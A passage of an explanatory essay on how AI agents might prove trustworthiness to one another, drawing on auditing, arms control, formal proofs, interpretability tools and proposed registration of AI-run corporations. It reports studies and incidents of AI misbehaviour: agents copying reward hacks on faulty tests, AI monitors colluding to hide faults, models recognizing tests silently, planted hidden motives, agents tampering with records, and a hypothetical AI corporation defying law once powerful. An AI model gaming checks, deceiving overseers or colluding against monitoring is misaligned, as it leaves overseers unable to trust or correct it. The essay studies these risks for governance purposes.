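Some agents may be unable to prove anything about themselves, perhaps because they run on systems that keep no reliable records. Like sellers with no evidence of their quality, these agents would make silence safer for others with something to hide. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes a 1985 model of this effect by the accounting researcher Ronald Dye.

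Suppose that agents' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that a quarter of them, good and bad alike, can't prove theirs. The rest can prove it for free and disclose only if their quality is above some level T. The silent agents then fall into two groups:

- those that can't prove anything, who are 1/4 of all agents and have an average quality of 50
- those that could but don't, who are (3/4) × (T/100) of all agents and have an average quality of T/2.

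Partners can't tell these groups apart, so they value any silent agent at the average of both. An agent with quality T is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so T must equal that average:

T = [(1/4) × 50 + (3/4) × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [1/4 + (3/4) × (T/100)]

Multiplying both sides by the bottom of the fraction gives

T/4 + 3T²/400 = 12.5 + 3T²/800

and multiplying by 800 and collecting terms gives

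3T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0

The positive solution is T = (−200 + 400)/6, or about 33.

Half of all agents then stay silent, half of them because they have no proof and half to hide a quality below 33. Partners value all silent agents at 33, including an honest agent with a quality of 80 that cannot prove it and an agent with a quality of 10 that says nothing.

Reducing the number of agents that can't prove anything helps only slowly. If they were a tenth of all agents, silence would still be worth about 24, and if they were a hundredth, about 9. The model also assumes that nobody chooses to be in this group, but a bad agent's owner could put it there by switching off its logs.

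Partners would also need to draw the right conclusions from silence. Agents may handle enough deals to learn this faster than the people in Jin and colleagues' experiments did. But they could also become too suspicious, since a silent agent may only be guarding secrets, as a rival state might.

### Passing the test

If an agent's owner chooses and pays its inspector, the inspection has the same weakness as issuer-pays credit ratings. Two agents could instead adopt rules like those in the Gujarat experiment. The managers of a common fund would pick and pay the inspector, and a second inspector would repeat some of the checks.

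An honest inspector also needs tests that the agent can't recognize, unlike the ones Volkswagen's cars passed. An inspector could disguise its tests as ordinary requests, such as small customer orders. If an agent cheated in one deal in 1,000 and couldn't recognize the tests, 60 random tests would have about a 6% chance of catching it, but 5,000 would have a 99% chance. Software can easily run that many tests, though a Victorian auditor couldn't have.

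A certificate can also become outdated if an owner changes the agent's instructions or gives it new tools after certification, like the old hygiene stickers that English restaurants left in their windows. In the ISO 14001 studies, the certified factories that really improved were those where staff kept monitoring the factory's effects on the environment. An agent's partners would likewise learn more from records of its recent deals than from a certificate alone, especially if the other parties to those deals kept the records.

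Even a sound test of a single agent may not predict how it will behave among others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test had the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the tests, and an honest agent could report the faulty test.

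In the main model Vaid studied, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. After seeing a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. An inspector who tested the agents only when they worked alone would have had little warning of this.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from copying them. When an AI reviewer decided which work to accept, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats in the record cheated too. They could learn the method from the record, even though it was marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, about 12% of agents were cheating three rounds later, compared with 30% when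 honest agents stayed silent. Warnings were much less effective once the check had accepted a cheat.

These numbers support only limited conclusions. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task had a faulty test, and nobody in the large networks cheated on the next problem. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Real incidents are harder to interpret. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that the OpenAI agents that found the unauthorized message board in July 2026 were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

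Still, the results matter here because agents can learn to cheat from the same shared record that lets them check each other's work. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

Agents may also use each other's trust against the people who oversee them. Some safety methods have one AI system check another, and the check is worthless if the two cooperate to hide a fault. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of such collusion. In their simulations, the programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. A developer might therefore want its agents to be transparent to customers and suppliers but not to the AI systems that monitor them.

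### Cheaper proofs

Verification becomes more attractive as it takes less work, and for some kinds of software the work required is falling fast. A machine-checked proof shows by logic that a program has a stated property, and a small checking program confirms every step. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), it took about 3 person-years to verify CompCert, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, and about 20 to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

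Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) described how Claude wrote a complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days with little human help.

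These proofs could reduce the problem of who pays the inspector. An agent's owner can write the proof itself, because the agent's partner can run the checking program and, unlike with an auditor's opinion, does not have to trust the author.

But the software proofs are quite narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries, and show that these programs will not crash on any input under 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip. They do not show that the libraries calculate the right answers, or that nothing can go wrong when other programs use them in different ways. Most ordinary PCs and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model, although Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026)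 reports a proof that covers one complete x86 program.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a verification company that benefits if customers agree, but the point is sound. Suppose an owner correctly proves that its agent's payment software will never approve a payment above $500. The agent could still spend $2,000 in four payments. A partner has to read what the proof covers as carefully as an investor in 1935 had to read an auditor's opinion.

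Another limit is that the proofs cover ordinary software, in which programmers can state what each part should do, and not an AI model's goals. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and nobody has a definition of "trustworthy" precise enough to prove that those numbers meet it. For now, an agent could use proofs to show that the software around its model limits the agent's spending or keeps complete records, but not that the model will deal honestly within those limits.

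Even this could make openness more common. In the adoption example, if cheaper proofs cut the cost of legibility from 5% of output to 1%, the threshold would fall from a quarter of partners to a twentieth. An agent that loses mainly by revealing secrets would save much less, unless the proof can keep those secrets hidden.

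## Where the comparison with human institutions fails

A machine-checked proof can show that an agent's software limits its spending, but not what the agent is trying to achieve. Human inspectors rarely had to find out anyone's aims. Auditors counted cash and stock, Moody worked out how easily a railroad could pay its interest, and American officers at Soviet bases counted missiles.

Inspectors usually didn't need to examine a party's aims because the facts they checked limited the harm it could do. A country that has destroyed its SS-20 missiles can't launch them, whatever its leaders want. An AI agent's abilities don't depend on a single asset in this way. A model that can draft an honest contract can also draft a misleading one, and its owner can't easily remove the second ability without damaging the first. The success of missile counts is therefore weak evidence that inspection would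 work between agents.

Partners can still limit what an agent controls. A buyer that pays only on delivery doesn't much need to know whether the seller's agent is honest. But an agent that negotiates for its owner for a month needs more freedom, and its partners have to judge how it will use that freedom. A merger would depend entirely on this judgement, because the new AI would control everything both sides own.

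### No second set of books

An auditor can check a company's ledger because its bank and customers recorded the same transactions. There is no such outside record of what an AI agent would do if a large fraud became profitable. Its past deals are some evidence, but an agent that would cheat only for a million dollars looks like an honest one until it has the chance to take that much.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that describes in English what a model is processing. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized when it was being tested without saying so. They had no independent record to check the tool's descriptions against, so they changed conditions that ought to matter and looked at whether the descriptions changed too.

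Readings were higher on most tests than in ordinary use and tended to fall when the researchers rewrote test questions to look like real requests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs that the model had recognized a test. In 7 of those 10 evaluations, the model never mentioned a test.

Such checks can show that a tool measures something real, but not how accurate it is. In one test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned being tested more often than the tool detected it. The tool had processed only 50 short pieces of a much longer response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

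Training data is the closest thing an AI model has to a second set of books. In another experiment, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed the biases of the system that scores a model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit those biases and hide this. When AI auditors could search only the part of the training data that contained these documents, they often found the study almost immediately.

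The developer holds the training data, so it is more like a company's own ledger than independent confirmation from its bank. An AI agent may also develop a motive that no particular document in the data explains.

### What inspectors can read in a network

An inspector can copy a neural network exactly and still not understand it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares AI models with the software that flies an airliner. When an autopilot fails, engineers can trace the fault to code that a person wrote. Training produces a model's hundreds of billions of steps by trial and error, and nobody can read them the way engineers read that code.

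Anthropic's tool, a natural language autoencoder, tries to make some of this readable:

1. Researchers take a list of numbers, called an activation, from inside the model while it works.
2. A second copy of the model turns the list into a few paragraphs of English.
3. A third copy, which sees only the English, tries to reconstruct the list.
4. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

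The score is

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than that guess, and 1 means they are perfect. The tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score measures whether the English description helps the third copy, not whether the description is true. The two copies could invent a private code, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the score improved. Training the copies on ordinary summaries first prevented this. The descriptions still sometimes mention phrases the model never saw, so the researchers give more weight to recurring themes than to details and look for other evidence.

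Researchers tested a description of Claude's activation by editing it. Claude was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description mentioned this plan. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The description evidently captured something that affected what the model wrote.

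In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors tried to find a motive planted in Claude Haiku 3.5 that led the model to put chocolate in every recipe, among other odd behaviors. Without access to the training data, auditors that used the autoencoders identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

Twenty attempts, each with a 12% chance of finding the motive, would have a 92% chance of finding it at least once if they were independent, but auditors using the same tool probably miss the same things. In a real inspection, nobody would know whether there was a motive to find, or which of 20 conflicting reports was right.

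Other experiments have had mixed results. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with planted objectives, such as promoting an imaginary dessert. In all six pairs of runs, the feature that matched the objective ranked first. But the researchers ranked the features by comparing transcripts that showed the objective with others that didn't, so they already knew which behavior to look for.

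For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models that each hid one of 14 troubling behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the suspect model, so skilful questioning worked at least as well as examining the model's internals. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and was lower when they had trained the model harder not to confess. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that tools that find planted behaviours may work less well on those that arise naturally.

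Researchers disagree about how far work on interpreting neural networks can go. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued in a blog post that networks may be much easier to understand than researchers had thought. One neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cars and cats for no apparent reason, until Cammarata found that it was detecting a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

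Two leading teams no longer aim to understand networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would concentrate on more immediate safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves inspectors with less to read. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

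### Agents that can be copied or replaced

DeAngelo's argument that a large auditor has more to lose assumes that the auditor will still be in business, under the same name, when a scandal breaks. An agent's owner can delete it, change its instructions or start a copy under a new name within seconds, so reputation and the threat of a lawsuit are weaker deterrents for an agent than for a company.

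*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets Claude improve his slow internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and he can't find out who was running the one that approved the connection.

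Hadfield proposes that governments require agents to register, as companies do. Someone suing a company can look up where to send the legal papers without tracking down its shareholders. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, just as employers check that a person may legally work. A government could then stop most of an agent's business by suspending its registration.

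Registration would show who is responsible for an agent, but not whether the agent has changed since inspectors tested it. Hadfield notes that outsiders who test a private model over the internet can't easily tell whether its developer changes it afterwards. A register could store a hash of the tested model so that partners could detect a change.

But an agent's conduct also depends on its instructions and memories. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, might cooperate or compete. If the hash covered the instructions too, every harmless update would make the agent look like a different agent.

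### Corporations run by AI

Arbel and colleagues want AI agents to act through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and the agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, which its owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could grant other agents limited permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100. A seller could check an agent's digital signature against a public register in well under a second and see whether the agent was allowed to make the purchase. The signatures would also link each action to the A-corp and its owner.

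They also argue that incentives would turn this shifting group of agents into something the law can treat as one party:

1. Agents need money and computing power to achieve any goal.
2. If they can hold these only through A-corps, the manager of an A-corp will guard its assets.
3. The manager will share wide powers only with agents that have the same goals, because others would spend the assets on something else.
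4. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money and disappear.
5. The survivors will behave as if each had one stable set of goals, so fines will influence them.

Outsiders would not need to know how many agents an A-corp contained or what those agents wanted. A prospective partner could learn what the A-corp owned and what its agents had authority to do, but not whether it planned to keep its promises. Its goal could be dishonest even if it pursued that goal very consistently.

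The threat of losing assets is also limited because an A-corp can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an A-corp has $10,000 and can gain $20,000 from a fraud, and its managers will spend the gain before anyone sues. A court can then take only the original $10,000, so the fraud is profitable even if it is certain to be discovered. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue the owners of A-corps that hold too little money, which would help when the owners are rich enough and within the courts' reach.

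They also consider an A-corp that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop obeying the law. They expect that other A-corps that profit from the legal system would defend it, and that lawful trade would make rebellion less attractive. This seems reasonable for an agent that wants steady income, but less reasonable for one that expects to take everything.

Arbel and colleagues expect partners in large deals to ask for registration, but they don't think voluntary adoption will be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. Careless customers may accept forged credentials, and some buyers would rather not know who they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues want the law to make agents register before they take significant actions in public, and to make businesses check for registration. Audits spread widely in the United States without such a law, but mainly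 among companies whose investors could refuse to buy shares.

### Learning from scandals

Courts and regulators backed most of the human institutions, including many that began privately. Investors could sue a company that lied in its prospectus, and Volkswagen's regulators could refuse to approve its next cars. Arms control had no such court, and New START's inspections ended when relations between the United States and Russia broke down. Agents in different countries may also lack a court that can enforce their agreements, and even a good court is slow compared with agents that make thousands of deals a day.

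Regulators also know much less about AI than the companies do. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators to help close this gap. A government would set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would write technical rules to achieve it and enforce them. But each AI developer would choose its own regulator, so the scheme could repeat the problems of issuer-pays credit ratings unless the government was willing to revoke regulators' licences.

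Much of what made inspection reliable came from failures. Auditors began to attend stock counts routinely after the McKesson & Robbins fraud, and after Enron, Congress barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. These lessons took decades to accumulate, and each could be applied to the many companies that remained. AI models change so quickly that a lesson about one may not fit the next.

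Two AIs that merge irreversibly can't learn from the experience. If one lied about its goals, the other no longer exists to complain or be more careful next time. Other AIs might learn from the mistake, but the merged AI would have a strong reason to hide it. The two could rehearse with copies of themselves and a small sum of money, but an AI that planned to cheat could behave well in the rehearsal.

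### Copies and replays

AI agents are in some ways easier to inspect than companies. An inspector can give two identical copies of an agent the same task, with one detail changed for one of them, but can't run a factory through the same week twice.

Anthropic's researchers investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. When they changed "vodka" in the message to "champagne" and ran it again, the model still answered in Russian, so that word alone wasn't the cause. Their tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. A company's managers might never be able to explain their own mistake so precisely.

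Replays are less reliable for an agent that has worked with others. The inspector needs complete records of the websites the agent used and the messages it received, and agents can tamper with records, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Models also generate text partly at random, so a replay may differ from the original run. But the inspector can run the replay a hundred times and count how often the agent misbehaves, which a court can't do with a human witness.

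Testing many copies doesn't help much if all of them recognize the test. Anthropic found signs of recognition on 26% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned a test. Testing a thousand copies also won't reveal a fault that appears only in a situation the inspector hasn't thought of.

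### Inspectors that forget

Unlike a human inspector, an AI inspector might be able to forget a trade secret. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how this could work. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all of one organisation's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers to both organisations, along with whether it had good access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterwards, the operator deletes the data from the auditor's servers, and could also erase the copy of the auditor that read it.

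This could ease the trade-off between transparency and security more than any scanner or sealed box has. It would also avoid the main weakness of the issuer-pays model, because both sides choose the auditor. Forethought suggests early uses such as showing investors that a company is viable without disclosing its detailed accounts.

Forethought thinks the most useful versions would be technically difficult to build because they would have to be extremely reliable. An organisation might alter its data or show the auditor a complete fake of its computer systems. Forethought proposes prototypes that try to detect such fakes. Both sides would also need proof that the hardware was running the agreed auditor and that nothing could leak out. The same secrecy could help companies fix prices or conspirators plan a coup.

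The answers can reveal secrets too. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any whole-dollar price between $1 and $1 million, so a buyer free to choose the questions could find out the lowest price a seller would accept. The two sides would have to agree on a short list of questions in advance.

Deletion also makes the auditor harder to check. American inspectors judge an accounting firm by reading its working papers, which is how they found serious faults in Chinese audits. If an AI auditor's data and reasoning have been deleted, nobody can check later whether it made a mistake. An independent third party could keep an encrypted copy for a few years, but that copy would also contain the secret information.

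### The institutions people remember

The historical evidence probably makes inspection look more successful than it was. Institutions that lasted left archives and had successors who wrote their histories, while many failed schemes left little behind.

Suppose people once tried 100 inspection schemes and 30 of them worked. If historians can find records of 24 of the successes but only seven of the 70 failures, they will calculate a success rate of 77% (24 of 31), when the true rate was 30%. They may also misjudge why the successful schemes worked. If every recorded success used surprise visits, the visits will look essential, even though most of the unrecorded failures may have used them too.

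Some of the studies described earlier have gaps of this kind. Bourveau and colleagues could examine only companies whose annual reports survive, and Vaynman's count of arms control agreements leaves out those governments considered but never signed. The Gujarat experiment and the studies of the 1964 disclosure law are less biased in this way, because the researchers started with all the factories or companies they could identify, not just the successes. But those factories and companies had little choice about being inspected, so these studies provide less evidence about why anyone would volunteer.

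Scandals create a bias in the other direction. Enron is famous, while thousands of sound audits at other companies in the same year attracted no attention. Scandals may therefore make established forms of inspection look worse than they are, while new forms look more likely to succeed because failed schemes are forgotten. The second bias matters more for AI agents because they have no established system for inspecting one another.
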